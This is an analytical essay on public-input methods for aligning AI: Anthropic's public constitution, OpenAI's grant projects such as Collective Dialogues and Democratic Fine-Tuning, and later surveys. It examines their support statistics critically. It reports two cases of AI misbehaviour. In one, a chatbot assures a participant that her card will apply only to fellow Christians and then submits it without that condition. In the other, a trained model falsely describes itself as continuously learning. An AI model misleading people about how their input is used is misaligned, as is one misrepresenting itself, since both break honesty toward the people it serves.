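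Merging statements after the vote can change the level of support. If 85% of people approve of each of three statements, the share who approve of all three can be anywhere from 55% to 85%, depending on how much the objectors overlap. One merger combined a request for a kind, honest and helpful AI with two others, including one for an AI that is "only objective to the truth". The result was a request for an AI that is "kind, honest, objective and helpful", and its support among the original voters is unknown because they voted before the merger.

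Merging similar statements also removed a sign of what people cared about. The researchers reduced ten participant statements about bias and objectivity to four. In their 2023 blog post, Huang and colleagues say they debated this and were unsure they had chosen correctly, because keeping the duplicates would have better preserved majority opinions. But people may have submitted the same idea only because Polis had not shown them the earlier version.

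The appendix documents the mergers in a table, which is more than most such projects offer, but one row contains a mistake. For the rule about accepting people of different races, ages, religions, sexual orientations and economic backgrounds, the table lists two statements about asking users for clarification, which belong in the next row. Readers therefore can't use the table to trace where the rule on acceptance came from.

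Huang and colleagues do not report a vote on the finished constitution or a repeat of the original vote. The votes did not include participants' reasons. Anthropic describes Polis as a platform for "online deliberative processes", but the researchers suggest that deliberation between participants might have produced a more reflective result.

The score also applied to each statement separately, so it did not test whether the rules worked together. The constitution favours both the response most likely to go along with a conversation "without filter" and the least toxic response. The researchers left the model to resolve such conflicts. *Beyond Preferences* (2026), which derives principles from people's reasons, includes coherence as one of its criteria for a constitution, meaning that the principles must not contradict one another.

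Rating statements one by one can also repeatedly leave the same people without a rule they care about. *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation* (2026) measures how well a whole selection covers participants' opinions by finding the opinion that differs most from everything selected. Applying such a measure to Anthropic's data could show whether the 95 ideas neglected some participants' concerns. The proportional veto core, which gives larger coalitions more power to block a statement, is another alternative to a fixed cut-off. Gelauff cites a 2024 randomised trial by Venkat in which participants felt better represented by a summary made with a social-choice method than by the one from Polis.

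### How the trained model performed

On general knowledge, mathematics and helpfulness, the model trained on the public constitution and the one trained on Anthropic's were practically equal.

| Test | Public constitution | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge and language (MMLU) | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness (Elo score) | 6 ± 9.1 | 8 ± 9.2 |
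| Harmlessness (Elo score) | 0 ± 8.9 | 22 ± 8.9 |

Elo scores rank models using the results of many pairwise comparisons. Here, raters talked to two models at once and chose the response they preferred. Huang and colleagues label the last row "harmlessness" in their text but "harmfulness" in their table, which would reverse its meaning. They also interpret the 22-point difference as a sign that the model with Anthropic's constitution was more *helpful*. Harmlessness is the most likely reading, because raters were choosing the better response, so a higher score should be good. On that reading, the model with Anthropic's constitution has a slight lead, equivalent to winning about 53% of comparisons. Huang and colleagues call this difference barely significant, whereas the earlier blog post reported no significant difference.

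The clearest result in favour of the public constitution came from BBQ, a test of social bias. Some of its questions leave out the information needed to answer them, to test whether a model relies on stereotypes. The public model had lower bias on all nine dimensions, including age, religion and race, although the blog post describes the overall difference as small.

Another test, OpinionQA, compares a model's answers to survey questions with those of Americans of different political views. The public model did worse on this test, with answers 2 to 3 percentage points less representative of every political group, from very liberal to very conservative. The researchers think it refused to give an opinion more often because the public constitution stresses impartiality. If so, the model may have lost points for doing what the participants had asked. The same reluctance might have helped it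 on the bias test, where the right answer is often that there is not enough information, but the researchers did not examine this.

Huang and colleagues admit that they have no direct measure of how closely the models follow their rules. Instead, they give examples of the two models answering differently in ways that match those rules. For instance, the public model explained why the moon landings were real, and the other declined to take a view. But two of the researchers wrote the prompts to bring out such differences, so the examples don't show how often the models differ in this way.

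Some examples also show rules conflicting. One rule in the public constitution favours responses that indicate "learning from mistakes and improvement". When asked whether it could learn new things, the public model answered "Absolutely!" and described itself as continuously learning. This answer appeared to follow that rule but neglect several others about truthfulness. The other model's answer, that it does not learn from new experiences, was more accurate.

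The researchers trained both models on the same prompts, which they had not adapted to the public's concerns. They call this "likely a mistake", since some principles may not have been relevant to any of the prompts. Those principles may therefore have had little influence on the training.

*C3AI* later tested adherence to individual principles directly, on models trained for that study. Those models followed negatively worded principles well but had difficulty with positively worded ones. A model trained on the public constitution might have the same difficulty, because more than half of the constitution's rules describe good qualities, such as friendliness, instead of what to avoid. The same study found that positively worded principles matched people's preferences better, so rewriting them all as prohibitions might create a different problem.

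### From a list of rules to a long explanation

The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP) presented the 2023 exercise as a pilot of one way to bring public input into AI development. Anthropic has since changed the kind of document it uses. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic rewrites Claude's guiding principles*, reported in January 2026 that the company was moving away from training its model on a simple list. The new constitution has 79 pages according to *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, and 84 according to Mor, Abend and colleagues in *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*. It explains the reasons for the values Anthropic wants its model to have, and names the model as its main reader.

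Group-aware consensus would be hard to apply to this document. It scores short statements that people can judge separately, and a long text of connected reasons loses much of its meaning when divided. A vote on the whole text would not help much either, because a person might accept most of it but strongly reject two pages. Participants could instead judge how the model behaves in particular cases, which would also reveal disagreements about what words like "respectful" mean in practice.

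SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that Anthropic's customers can compare the model's responses with the new constitution and send feedback if they find a mismatch. This feedback comes from customers who choose to send it, and it concerns whether the model follows the rules, so a customer who objects to a rule the model follows has no mismatch to report.

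## The support figures reported by OpenAI's grant projects

Several teams in OpenAI's grant program looked for rules that different groups of people could accept. One team found that 75% to 81% of its voters supported its policies, and another reported 93% support for its guidelines. Readers can't use these percentages to rank the projects, because the teams asked different people different questions, and the team that reported 93% had filtered out unpopular guidelines.

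### Ten teams and no common measure

A committee of OpenAI employees and outside experts in democratic governance chose the ten teams from applicants in 113 countries. According to OpenAI, the committee wanted a range of backgrounds and approaches. The teams included people from law, journalism, peace-building and machine learning.

OpenAI encouraged the teams to document their work in a common format, with "process cards" and "run reports". AI Objectives Institute's *Process Card* for Talk to the City, a tool used in one of the projects, lists the developers, the version, the maturity of the method, the software it uses and its intended use. As intended, such documents made it easier for teams to borrow from one another. They describe the teams' work but do not provide a shared test of its success.

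OpenAI let each team choose its own measures, so its closing summary reports each finding in that team's terms. Some teams, such as Generative Social Choice, Democratic Fine-Tuning, Inclusive.AI and Case Law, chose measures other than support. A general scale came only later, when *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) proposed "Democracy Levels", partly to help people evaluate such efforts.

### How Collective Dialogues wrote its policies

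The best-documented support figures come from Collective Dialogues. Konya and colleagues ran their process three times with samples of the US public to write guidelines on how AI assistants should handle medical advice, wars and conflicts, and vaccine information. Each run took about two weeks, cost around $10,000 and involved at least 1,500 people, 1,000 of whom took part only in the final vote.

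A run began with 250 to 300 people on Remesh, an online discussion platform. They read background material, answered open questions and voted on some of one another's answers. Nobody could read hundreds of answers, so software predicted how each person would have voted on the rest. For each answer, the researchers then took the lowest level of agreement among the demographic groups, which they call bridging agreement. If 80% of Democrats and 50% of Republicans agree with an answer, and every other group falls in between, its bridging agreement is 50%.

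GPT-4 turned the answers with the highest bridging agreement into policy clauses. It also estimated how strongly an answer supported each clause, from 0 to 1, and the software multiplied this estimate by the answer's bridging agreement. For example, one clause was that the AI should link to reputable medical sources. The answer behind it had a bridging agreement of 0.6 and a support estimate of 0.8, which gave a score of 0.48. GPT-4 typically produced 30 to 40 clauses, and the organisers reviewed them and picked 7 to 15.

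Konya and colleagues call the resulting draft a strong reflection of informed public consensus. That description is generous, since both numbers in the score are partly software estimates. The draft still needed a vote by real people to support it, and the later stages included one.

First, experts whom the organisers found through their personal networks suggested changes. They included doctors, AI policy specialists and United Nations staff. The draft on medical advice had mentioned "trusted sources" without defining them, and the doctors pointed out that medicine has a rough hierarchy of evidence. The organisers added a clause ranking sources from medical society guidelines at the top to doctors' opinions at the bottom.

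In the final vote, this clause got 64% support, the second-lowest figure in the medical policy. Expert advice may therefore have made the policy clearer but less popular. However, a similar ranking got 73% in the vaccine policy, so people don't seem to object to the idea itself.

A second sample of the public then commented on the revised draft and gave reasons for and against supporting it. The organisers adjusted the text again and collected the most popular reasons on both sides. The 1,000 final voters saw these reasons alongside the policy, so unlike respondents to most opinion polls, they encountered at least some arguments against it.

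Participants voted on each clause and on the policy as a whole. When the researchers asked about the whole policy before and after the clause votes, support was higher afterwards every time. Konya and colleagues treat this as basic evidence that people had deliberated. But someone who has just approved ten clauses may find it awkward to reject the whole policy. The plan for the final session puts the question about the whole policy after the clause votes, so the published figures probably come from the later, higher measurement.

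### Support in every group

The table shows the share of voters who supported each policy.

| Policy | All | Democrats | Independents | Republicans | Least supportive group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 75% | 78% | 72% | 74% | 70% (a tie between women, Black voters, the non-religious and those with a high-school education or less) |
| Wars and conflicts | 81% | 85% | 79% | 77% | 75% (religious but not Christian) |
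| Vaccine information | 78% | 87% | 76% | 72% | 72% (Republicans) |

OpenAI summarises the party figures as "over 72%" for all the policies, although two of them are exactly 72%.

A result like this is much harder to get than a majority. Suppose 90% of Democrats, half of independents and 10% of Republicans support a policy. With roughly the mix of parties in these samples, about 53% of voters support it, so it wins a majority vote even though nearly all Republicans oppose it. It would fall far short under a rule that required 70% support in each party.

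Konya and colleagues also give a formula that covers both rules and everything in between. It takes a weighted average of the groups' support, with these weights:

weight of a group = e^(α × (lowest group's support − this group's support)) × (group's share of the population)^β

With α at 0 and β at 1, each group counts in proportion to its size, and the example scores 53%. As α rises, the least supportive group counts for more and the score falls towards 10%. The team used the extreme version, in which only the least supportive group counts, but considers the right choice an open question.

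The lowest-group figure is a strict test in one respect, because chance tends to make the lowest of many results a bit too low. The researchers compared 19 groups, some with little more than 100 people. In a group of 100, a result of 70% has a margin of error of about nine percentage points either way. True support in the least favourable group may therefore have been slightly higher than reported.

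The figure still measures only approval. The researchers didn't have participants vote on a rival policy, so it's impossible to tell how much of the support was due to the process. Guidelines that a few OpenAI employees wrote in an afternoon might have received just as much support.

The team said at an OpenAI demonstration day in September 2023 that its high support across groups might only mean that it had picked an uncontentious issue. The run on vaccines was a tougher test, and 72% of Republicans supported the result. But rules on a divisive subject aren't necessarily divisive. One of the most popular clauses, with 94% support, told the AI always to suggest consulting a medical professional. The clause on what to do when doctors disagree got 64%.

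Another example is the popular clause on regular updating, which is roughly that the guidelines should be expanded and updated as new issues arise. OpenAI reports average support of 85%, with 74% for medical advice, 92% for wars and conflicts, and 88% for vaccines. The clause doesn't specify how the AI should answer a question, so people who find the guidelines too strict and people who find them too lax can both vote for it, hoping the next version will be better.

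### The people whom the groups missed

In every session, a small group felt strongly that it was always wrong to stop AI assistants from answering certain questions. OpenAI reports that majority voting produced outcomes this group strongly disagreed with, but it doesn't give the group's size.

Checking support by demographic group does little to reveal such people unless they share an age, a religion or a party. If they make up 8% of every group, they lower support by at most eight points in each, and no group stands out. Polis might have found them, but only if they also voted alike on other statements.

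Konya and colleagues break down the votes on the medical policy by voters' attitude to AI. Their figures work out to about 75% of voters in support, 13% unsure and 12% against. The 12% may include both people who wanted no restrictions and people who wanted tighter ones, and the vote doesn't separate them.

The same breakdown has a much larger gap than any between parties. The comparison with the whole population uses a 2023 Pew Research Center survey.

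| Attitude to AI | Share of Americans (Pew) | Share of voters on medical policy | Supported the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| More excited than concerned | 10% | 31% | 87% |
| Equally excited and concerned | 36% | 43% | 78% |
| More concerned than excited | 52% | 26% | 54% |

If the researchers had counted people concerned about AI as one of their groups, the lowest support for the medical policy would have been 54% instead of 70%. About 260 voters were concerned, easily enough to count as a group. Whether a policy has support "across divides" depends on which divides researchers check, and attitude to AI is an obvious one to check for a policy about AI.

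People concerned about AI were also badly underrepresented. The team recruited through Prolific, a website where people take part in paid studies, and balanced its samples using census data, which doesn't include attitudes toward AI. People who sign up for online studies are probably more comfortable with technology than the average person, and OpenAI reports that other teams also found online recruits to be more optimistic about AI.

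Weighting the three rows by Pew's shares lowers support for the medical policy from 75% to about 66%. Konya and colleagues estimate that true support could be up to ten points lower in this case, the most skewed of the three. The weighting adjusts only for attitude to AI, but the samples had other gaps too. For example, 7% of voters were Hispanic, compared with 19% of the population. A clear majority of Americans probably still supports the policy, though the share is closer to two-thirds than three-quarters.

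Across all sessions, 87% of participants found the experience enjoyable or meaningful, 79% believed the organisers would use their contributions appropriately, and 75% said they would trust the process to create a policy reflecting informed public consensus. They answered after reading the organisers' description of the process, which may have made their answers more favourable. The share who said they would trust the process was 69% in the first session, 76% in the second and 82% in the third. Each session had different participants, so the rise doesn't mean that anyone's trust grew. Participants in the first session also had less information on which to base their answers, because there was no policy to look at yet.

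### Aligned, Recursive Public and Deliberation at Scale

Aligned is a website where people rate guidelines for AI models. Shaotran, Pesok and colleagues (2023) report in *Aligned* that tests with 680 participants produced a constitution of 30 guidelines with 93% overall support.

Energize AI (2023), the company behind the site, shared code with OpenAI that by default accepts a guideline only if it has at least five ratings and at least 80% of them are "helpful". If the 93% is the average for the accepted guidelines, it could not have been below 80%, whatever people thought of the rest.

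Five ratings are also very few. A guideline that only half of all users like has a 19% chance of getting at least four "helpful" ratings out of five. The code has a further safeguard, which it borrows from Community Notes, the system that Twitter used to choose which corrections to show under posts. It fits a model of this form to the ratings:

predicted rating = overall average + rater's generosity + guideline's general appeal + (rater's viewpoint × guideline's viewpoint)

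If a guideline is popular only with people of one viewpoint, the last term accounts for its popularity and its general appeal stays low. The guideline has to pass a threshold for general appeal as well as the 80% test. This is a sensible way to look for agreement across viewpoints, but a handful of ratings gives the model little data. Shaotran and colleagues also write that the platform inspires "confidence and enjoyment", but their summary includes no figure for this.

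*Recursive Public* (Devine, Krasodomski-Jones and colleagues, 2023) used Polis to ask an international group about priorities for governing AI. Chatham House, a British think tank, ran the project with the AI Objectives Institute and vTaiwan, a Taiwanese community that experiments with digital democracy. Participants voted on one another's statements, not on a finished policy. Of 389 statements, 307 reached at least 70% agreement and 171 reached at least 90%.

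Agreement was much rarer on a narrower question, whether an AI's answers on subjects like women's rights should depend on local culture and law. In a group of young people from around the world, only 2 of 51 statements reached 70% agreement. Devine and colleagues conclude that people who agree on broad questions may disagree on specific decisions. But when a Taiwanese group discussed the same question, 43 of 75 statements reached 70%, so the result also depends a lot on who takes part and what they write.

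Devine and colleagues recruited volunteers through websites, newsletters and professional contacts because they wanted to involve interested parties. In the international group, about half worked in or around AI and 65% were men. Devine and colleagues don't present the participants as a sample of the public, and they report no survey of trust in the process.

The researchers also asked Claude to summarise the young people's discussion, and the vote totals in its summary can't be right. The summary sorts 54 statements into three themes with 925 votes in total, but four statements quoted in the same report had 919 votes combined, which would leave six votes for the other fifty. The themes may be reasonable, and the researchers found that they matched a human summary well. But the totals would mislead anyone who used them to judge how much support each theme had.

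Deliberation at Scale, later renamed Common Ground, put people into small video calls to discuss statements, most of which they had written themselves. Innovation Origins' *What did OpenAI think of it?* quotes a team member on the last test, in which 449 participants expressed 6,835 opinions on 602 statements. The team was confident that people agreed on 226 of the statements, or 38%. Each statement received about eleven opinions on average, so many of these agreements must reflect the views of only a few people. Some participants complained that others had left mid-discussion or that nobody responded to them.

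OpenAI reports that people were more likely to think the public could help guide AI after taking part in Deliberation at Scale or Collective Dialogues. This is confidence in the public, which is different from trust in a particular method or approval of its results.

### Rappler and Ubuntu-AI

Rappler, a news organisation in the Philippines, compared AI and human moderators. It built a chat room where ChatGPT, under the name Rai, led the discussion, asked follow-up questions and suggested policy ideas based on the answers. Other participants talked to a human moderator, and some sessions used both. By 19 October, Rappler had held 15 sessions and collected 95 policy ideas.

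The number of ideas is weak evidence of how good or popular they were. The comparison in early feedback is more informative. More participants found the human-led discussions engaging, meaningful and trustworthy, and felt heard in them. People can find an AI's text agreeable and still prefer to talk to a person.

Rappler also found errors in the automatic transcripts that significantly changed what participants had said, especially when the participants were not native English speakers. OpenAI adds that speech recognition worked poorly with major Filipino languages such as Tagalog. An approval score taken at the end of a session wouldn't reveal these errors if the participants never saw the transcripts.

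Ubuntu-AI didn't ask people to approve rules. Ron Eglash, one of its leaders, told the University of Michigan that OpenAI had wanted deliberation on AI policy, and that his team had proposed democratizing the economics of AI instead. OpenAI agreed. *Interim Report for Ubuntu-AI* describes a platform meant to bring African artists and designers new funding, spread their work more widely and create a database for training AI. The relevant measures of success would be how much the artists earn and how much control they have over their work.

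### OpenAI's later surveys

After the grants, OpenAI formed a "Collective Alignment" team to collect public input and build it into its models. The team has focused mainly on the Model Spec, OpenAI's document setting out how its models should behave. By February 2025, when OpenAI published *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, it was running pilot studies in which around 1,000 people reviewed model behaviour and proposed rules.

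OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (August 2025) describes a larger exercise. About 1,000 people in 19 countries read prompts where the ideal answer is a matter of opinion, ranked four possible responses to each, and explained their choices. OpenAI then had a reasoning model rank the same responses according to the Model Spec, which the participants had not read, and found that people agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time.

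The 80% measures how often people's preferences matched one model's reading of the Model Spec, not how many people endorse the document. If OpenAI counted agreement pair by pair, even random rankings would match half the time. As OpenAI points out, the model had also learned from data on human preferences, so some of the agreement may come from that training rather than from the Spec.

Because people judged actual answers rather than principles, the exercise also showed where their preferences differed from the model's rankings. They differed mostly on political content, sexual or graphic material, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

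OpenAI turned the disagreements into proposed changes in two ways. A researcher read the responses and suggested changes, and a model then checked whether participants' explanations supported them. An automated system also proposed changes and kept those that brought the model's rankings closer to the participants'. The automated method selects proposals by the same kind of agreement it is meant to improve, much as the Habermas Machine selects drafts by predicted endorsement.

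OpenAI adopted some of the proposals, deferred some and rejected others. It did not show the final proposals to the participants, and it acknowledges that its interpretation may not match what they meant. A person who ranked a blunt answer first might not support a general rule favouring bluntness.

DemNext's *Public deliberation can't be an afterthought in AI governance* raises a more basic objection to public-input exercises run by AI companies: the companies still set the agenda, and the results don't bind them. Both points apply to the 2025 exercise, in which OpenAI chose the prompts and decided which changes to accept. A high rate of agreement on questions the company picked can't show whether people would have picked the same ones. A company does have reasons to keep the final say, since participants judged single answers and had no way to consider risks such as mass political manipulation.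 OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* lists collective alignment among the public feedback mechanisms the company is investing in.

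## Grant projects that measured more than support

Four of the ten teams that OpenAI funded studied questions that the percentage of participants in support can't answer. The Generative Social Choice team asked whether a set of statements gives every sizeable group its share. The Democratic Fine-Tuning team asked which values people consider wiser than others. Inclusive.AI recorded how strongly people felt, and the Case Law team had people judge particular cases instead of general rules. Only Generative Social Choice offers a mathematical guarantee. The other projects offer votes, judgments and participants' own impressions as evidence.

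### A slate in place of one statement

A single statement that a divided group can accept usually leaves out whatever divides it. In *Generative Social Choice*, Fish, Gölz and colleagues (2023) therefore propose a method that turns people's written opinions into a slate, a short list of statements that each represent an equal share of the participants. With 100 participants and five statements, each statement represents 20 people.

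They call their standard for a fair slate balanced justified representation. Suppose there are n participants and k statements, and u_i(α) is the rating that participant i would give to statement α. A matching pairs each participant i with one statement on the slate, written ω(i), and gives every statement the same number of people, up to rounding. The slate meets the standard if, for some such matching, there is no coalition C, statement α and rating θ with:

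|C| ≥ n/k, and u_i(α) ≥ θ > u_i(ω(i)) for every person i in C

If a group is large enough to deserve a statement, and all its members would rate the same text α at θ or higher, then at least one of them must have a statement that they rate at θ or higher. The text α can be any possible statement, including one nobody has written yet.

Assigning equal numbers of people to each statement prevents a slate from giving a minority too many statements. Suppose two-thirds of people like statements A and A′, and the other third like B and B′. The slate A, B, B′ meets an older standard without the balancing rule, because everyone likes at least one statement, but it gives two of the three statements to a third of the people. It fails the balanced version because some of the majority would have to be assigned B or B′, which they dislike.

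### Building the slate

The procedure relies on two kinds of query to a language model. A rating query, DISC(i, α), returns the rating that participant i would give to statement α. A generating query, GEN(S, r), returns the statement whose r-th highest rating among the people in S is as high as possible. If r is 1, this could be a statement that one person loves and everyone else hates. If r is the size of S, it is the statement with the highest minimum rating, which tends towards the lowest common denominator.

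The procedure sets r, the number of people each statement has to represent, to n/k. It generates a statement, matches it with the r people who rate it highest, sets those people aside and repeats with the rest.

Suppose five more supporters of votes at 16 join the invented voting-age group, so that eight people are in favour and only Chloe and Ewa are against. The eight could easily outvote them on a single statement. But in a slate of five, each statement represents two people, so Chloe and Ewa are a large enough group to earn one. Both would give 5 out of 6 to a text that keeps the voting age at 18 because sixteen-year-olds will vote as their parents tell them. The rounds might go like this:

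| Round | Statement generated | Second-highest rating | People matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Lower the age, because taxpayers should have a vote | 6 | Ana and a newcomer |
| 2 | Lower the age once schools teach politics | 6 | Ben and Dev |
| 3 | Keep the age at 18, because of parents' influence | 5 | Chloe and Ewa |
| 4 | Lower the age for local elections first | 4 | Two newcomers |
| 5 | Lower the age and make voting compulsory | 3 | Two newcomers |

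Chloe and Ewa's text loses the first two rounds because pairs of supporters rate other statements even higher, but those supporters then leave. The proof of the guarantee uses the same idea. In the first round that removes any member of a coalition, the whole coalition is still present at the start, so at least n/k people would rate its text at θ or higher. The generating query must find a statement that does at least as well, so everyone matched in that round, including the coalition member, rates it at θ or higher.

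This protects a group only partly. If Chloe and Dev had both given 6 to some compromise, they could have left together in round 1, and Ewa might have ended up with a statement she can't stand. The slate would still meet the standard, because Ewa alone is not a fifth of the group. With 100 people and five statements, up to 19 members of a like-minded group can do badly this way. Nineteen is nearly all of a group of 20, but less than a third of a group of 60.

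### From the theorem to a language model

The theorem assumes perfect answers to both queries, which no language model can give. Models can also read only a limited amount of text at once. Fish and colleagues prove that no procedure can guarantee a fair slate if its generating queries cover too few people, with a limit slightly below n/k. Their proof relies on a contrived case with many statements that each please only one arbitrary set of people. If opinions have more structure, random samples of participants are enough to make a fair slate very likely. The sample size needed does not grow with the population, so the method could in principle work for a whole country.

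The researchers tested the rating query by surveying 100 US residents about abortion. OpenAI's GPT-4o received a participant's written answers and ratings of four statements, then predicted that participant's rating of a fifth. Across 500 predictions, the average error was 0.93 points on a seven-point scale. When two real ratings differed, the model put them in the right order 86.7% of the time.

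The generating query is harder to check because the participants whose opinions went into the statements never rated the results. In early attempts, the model's statements also tended to be "milquetoast" when it received many opinions at once, a blandness that worries the Habermas Machine's developers too. Writing statements for small clusters of like-minded people worked better.

In a sequel with the same main title, Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia extended the theory to queries that are only approximately optimal, and tried the method on proposals for improving a city and on drug reviews. The extension brings the theorem closer to what a model can do, although how much it guarantees in practice must still depend on the size of the model's errors.

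### How well the slates fitted people

For the OpenAI grant, the team applied the procedure in November 2023 to the question of how far chatbots should adapt to their users. It surveyed 100 US residents, generated five statements and showed them to a new sample of 100 people, 93 of whom felt that their assigned statement captured their view "mostly" or "perfectly".

The researchers assigned the statements after people had rated them, choosing the best overall fit with 20 people per statement. Each person had several chances of a good match, so the 93% is not comparable to the share who support a single policy. The topic also turned out not to be very divisive. Four of the five statements were about privacy and users' control over their data. This reflects what people had written, since 72 of the first 100 participants had raised at least one of these themes without prompting.

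A later version of the study tested the method on abortion, where people disagree much more. Three of the five resulting statements supported legal abortion as a woman's decision. One would make abortion illegal in most cases, and one would allow it in circumstances such as rape or danger to the mother's life. To check the proportions, Fish and colleagues counted how many of the original participants had liked each of five example statements best. About 60 of the 100 preferred one of two examples that supported legal abortion, 17 preferred one that restricted it to certain circumstances, and 15 preferred one that made it illegal.

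The remaining 8 preferred an example that allowed abortion in the first trimester and restricted it later. No statement on the slate clearly represents them, and the guarantee doesn't require one, because 8 people are fewer than 20. A larger slate would lower that threshold but take longer to read.

In a new sample of 100, 84 people gave a high rating to their assigned statement. GPT-4o also wrote five statements directly from the survey responses, without the procedure, and 78 people gave high ratings to those. The difference is small, so much of the good fit may come from offering people five statements by a capable model. The procedure's main advantage is that it gives a reason to expect fair treatment of groups the model might otherwise overlook.

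The researchers also looked for violations of the standard the slate was meant to meet. A violation would require at least 20 people to prefer the same alternative statement to the one assigned to them from the slate. At most 6 people preferred any one of GPT-4o's direct statements. This is reassuring, but the standard covers every possible statement, and a survey can test only a few.

Writing a slate also requires less agreement than writing a single statement. Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives*, note that a slate can protect minorities even if no individual statement in it reflects common ground. They instead study the proportional veto core, a guarantee for a single statement. The abortion slate describes the range of opinion well, but a legislator writing one law would still have to choose between its statements or find a compromise.

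### From an interview to a value card

Democratic Fine-Tuning began with a doubt about what people mean when they click "agree". In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) argue that supporting a rule such as "The AI should be fun" reveals little about a person's values. They define a value as a set of things that someone pays attention to when making a choice and that matter for their own sake. For example, when choosing a restaurant for dinner with an old friend, you might check that it is open and look for somewhere intimate enough to talk, but only the intimacy reflects a value.

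The team recruited 500 Americans, representative by age, sex and political affiliation. Each chose one of three difficult questions that a user might ask ChatGPT. In one, a Christian girl who is considering an abortion asks what she should do. In another, a parent asks how to make a ten-year-old do his homework. The last is about the weapons the January 6th rioters used.

A chatbot based on GPT-4 then asked the participant what ChatGPT should consider in its reply. If she answered with a slogan, it might ask what good that rule protects, when she had lived by it, or whom she admired for living by it. The chatbot condensed the conversation into a value card with a title, a short instruction and a list of things to pay attention to. Under the card "Igniting Curiosity", for example, ChatGPT should look for signs of genuine curiosity and ways to guide users towards their passions.

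Participants could ask for changes to their cards, and 97% completed a card. If the software found an existing card with the same meaning, it showed the participant that card instead. When the researchers asked participants about these merged cards, 95% felt well represented by them.

### How judgments form a graph

After the interview, participants compared cards. GPT-4 wrote stories about fictional people who had moved from one value to another. In one example, someone who used to care about instilling discipline realises that the real aim was a sense of achievement, and that curiosity is a better way to reach it. Each participant read three stories and answered "yes", "no" or "not sure" to whether the person had become wiser.

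Klingefjord and colleagues define a new value as wiser than an old one in a given context if someone who has learned to choose by the new value no longer needs the old one there. This could be because the new value makes clear what was important about the old one, or because it balances the old one with other concerns.

When a majority agreed that a change was wiser, the researchers added an arrow from the old card to the new one, labelled with a context such as "When advising someone in distress". The resulting network, which they call a moral graph, had 85 values and 100 arrows. They ranked the cards with PageRank, a method originally designed for web pages, in which an arrow from a high-ranking card counts for more. If people judge curiosity wiser than discipline, and patience wiser than curiosity, both judgments raise patience's rank, even if nobody compared it with discipline.

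The graph contained only one small cycle, in which the arrows led back to where they started, so the majority judgments were mostly consistent. But no theorem guarantees that the top card is the wisest. The ranking assumes that judgments can be chained together, and the researchers say this needs more study.

They also tested whether relevant experience could rise to the top without anyone choosing experts in advance. The software found 60 conversations in which participants mentioned having had or considered an abortion. The most common card in these conversations, "Informed Autonomy", appeared in 22% of them. As votes accumulated, it rose to the top under PageRank but slipped slightly in a simple count of votes. The paper's summary says that such "expert" values "often" rise to the top, but the paper gives detailed evidence for only this one card, in one of the three scenarios.

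### Participants' ratings of fairness

In the follow-up survey, 89.1% of participants felt well represented, 70.3% had learned something about other people's values, and 75.2% had gained respect for the other participants. The researchers also ran two Polis exercises with 300 people each, and their own process scored higher on every relevant question. These answers show how people experienced the process, but they don't measure whether the graph represented them accurately.

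The paper describes its 89% fairness figure in different ways. According to the main text, participants saw their own card beside one that others had judged wiser and one that others had judged less wise, and 89% thought their card's position was fair. The summary reports that 89% thought the final graph was fair, although participants judged the position of only one card and saw only two of its neighbours. An appendix reports that in 89% of cases, people whose value had lost a comparison endorsed the winning value over their own. Someone can accept a loss as fair without changing her mind, so fairness and endorsement are separate findings, even though the paper reports 89% for both.

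### Do "wiser" votes measure reasons?

A "wiser" vote contains more information than ordinary approval. The participant compares two values in a particular context and reads a story that gives a reason for moving from one to the other. She can answer "no" if she thinks the story merely swaps one good thing for another, a distinction that a count of supporters would not record.

However, GPT-4 wrote the reasons in the stories, under instructions to make each change seem like a plausible gain in wisdom. Participants didn't have to give their own reasons, so a "yes" could mean that they found the argument sound or just that they liked the ending. The small number of cycles doesn't settle this, because votes would also form few cycles if GPT-4's stories consistently favoured the same kinds of values and participants went along with them.

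One way to test this would be to show some participants an equally persuasive story in which discipline replaces curiosity. If most of them also called that change wiser, the votes would mainly reflect the writing. Klingefjord and colleagues report no such comparison, and they acknowledge not knowing how far a convincing story can sway people. They suggest replacing the invented stories with real ones from participants' conversations.

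The wording of the cards raises a similar problem. *Bringing AI Participation Down to Scale*, a 2024 comment on the grant program, opens with an exchange in which a participant's remark about "you and what you want to do" becomes a value about supporting others "without the imposition of other's agendas". This interpretation is reasonable, but it is more specific and polished than the remark.

A transcript in the Democratic Fine-Tuning paper shows a bigger change. One participant began by calling abortion murder. After a long conversation, she received a card called "Religious Adherence", which told ChatGPT to help users follow their religious beliefs. She objected that it should apply only to Christians, since she could not encourage anyone to follow a religion she considered false. The chatbot assured her that the card "wouldn't be used to guide interactions with all users". She accepted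 it, "but only with fellow Christians", and the chatbot submitted it without that condition.

The chatbot's assurance is hard to reconcile with the project's purpose of building a shared graph for training models. Her card also no longer contained her original claim about abortion. The researchers regard this as progress, because their method aims to find the personal value behind an ideological statement. They found that participants whose first answers were more ideological were just as likely as others to feel that their values expressed what they cared about. But whether abortion is murder is a separate moral question, and a process that replaces it with a question about faith can produce agreement without resolving the dispute.

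Participants selected cards from other scenarios as wise for their own scenario about as often (38.3%) as cards written for it (38.2%). The researchers take this as a sign that the values apply widely, but it might also mean that the cards are general enough to sound wise in almost any scenario.

The votes are best understood as endorsements of a comparison and an argument that an AI wrote. They could provide evidence of participants' reasons if participants had to explain their answers or respond to an opposing story.

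### Voting tokens and strength of feeling

The Inclusive.AI team measured how strongly participants felt by giving them tokens to spread over several statements. One method tested on the platform was quadratic voting, in which v votes on a statement cost v² tokens, so one vote costs 1 token and three votes cost 9.

Suppose Ana, Ben and Dev mildly favour lowering the voting age and spend 9 tokens each, while Chloe and Ewa strongly oppose it and spend 81 each. The supporters get nine votes in total and the opponents get 18, so the minority wins. If each token counted as one vote, the opponents would lead by 162 to 27. The quadratic rule still lets strong feelings count, but makes it harder for a few people to dominate.

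This does not guarantee a minority any particular result. Seven mild supporters would have 21 votes and defeat Chloe and Ewa. The tokens also measure feeling imperfectly, because someone who cares about only one statement can put all her tokens on it, while someone with equally strong views on ten statements has to divide hers.

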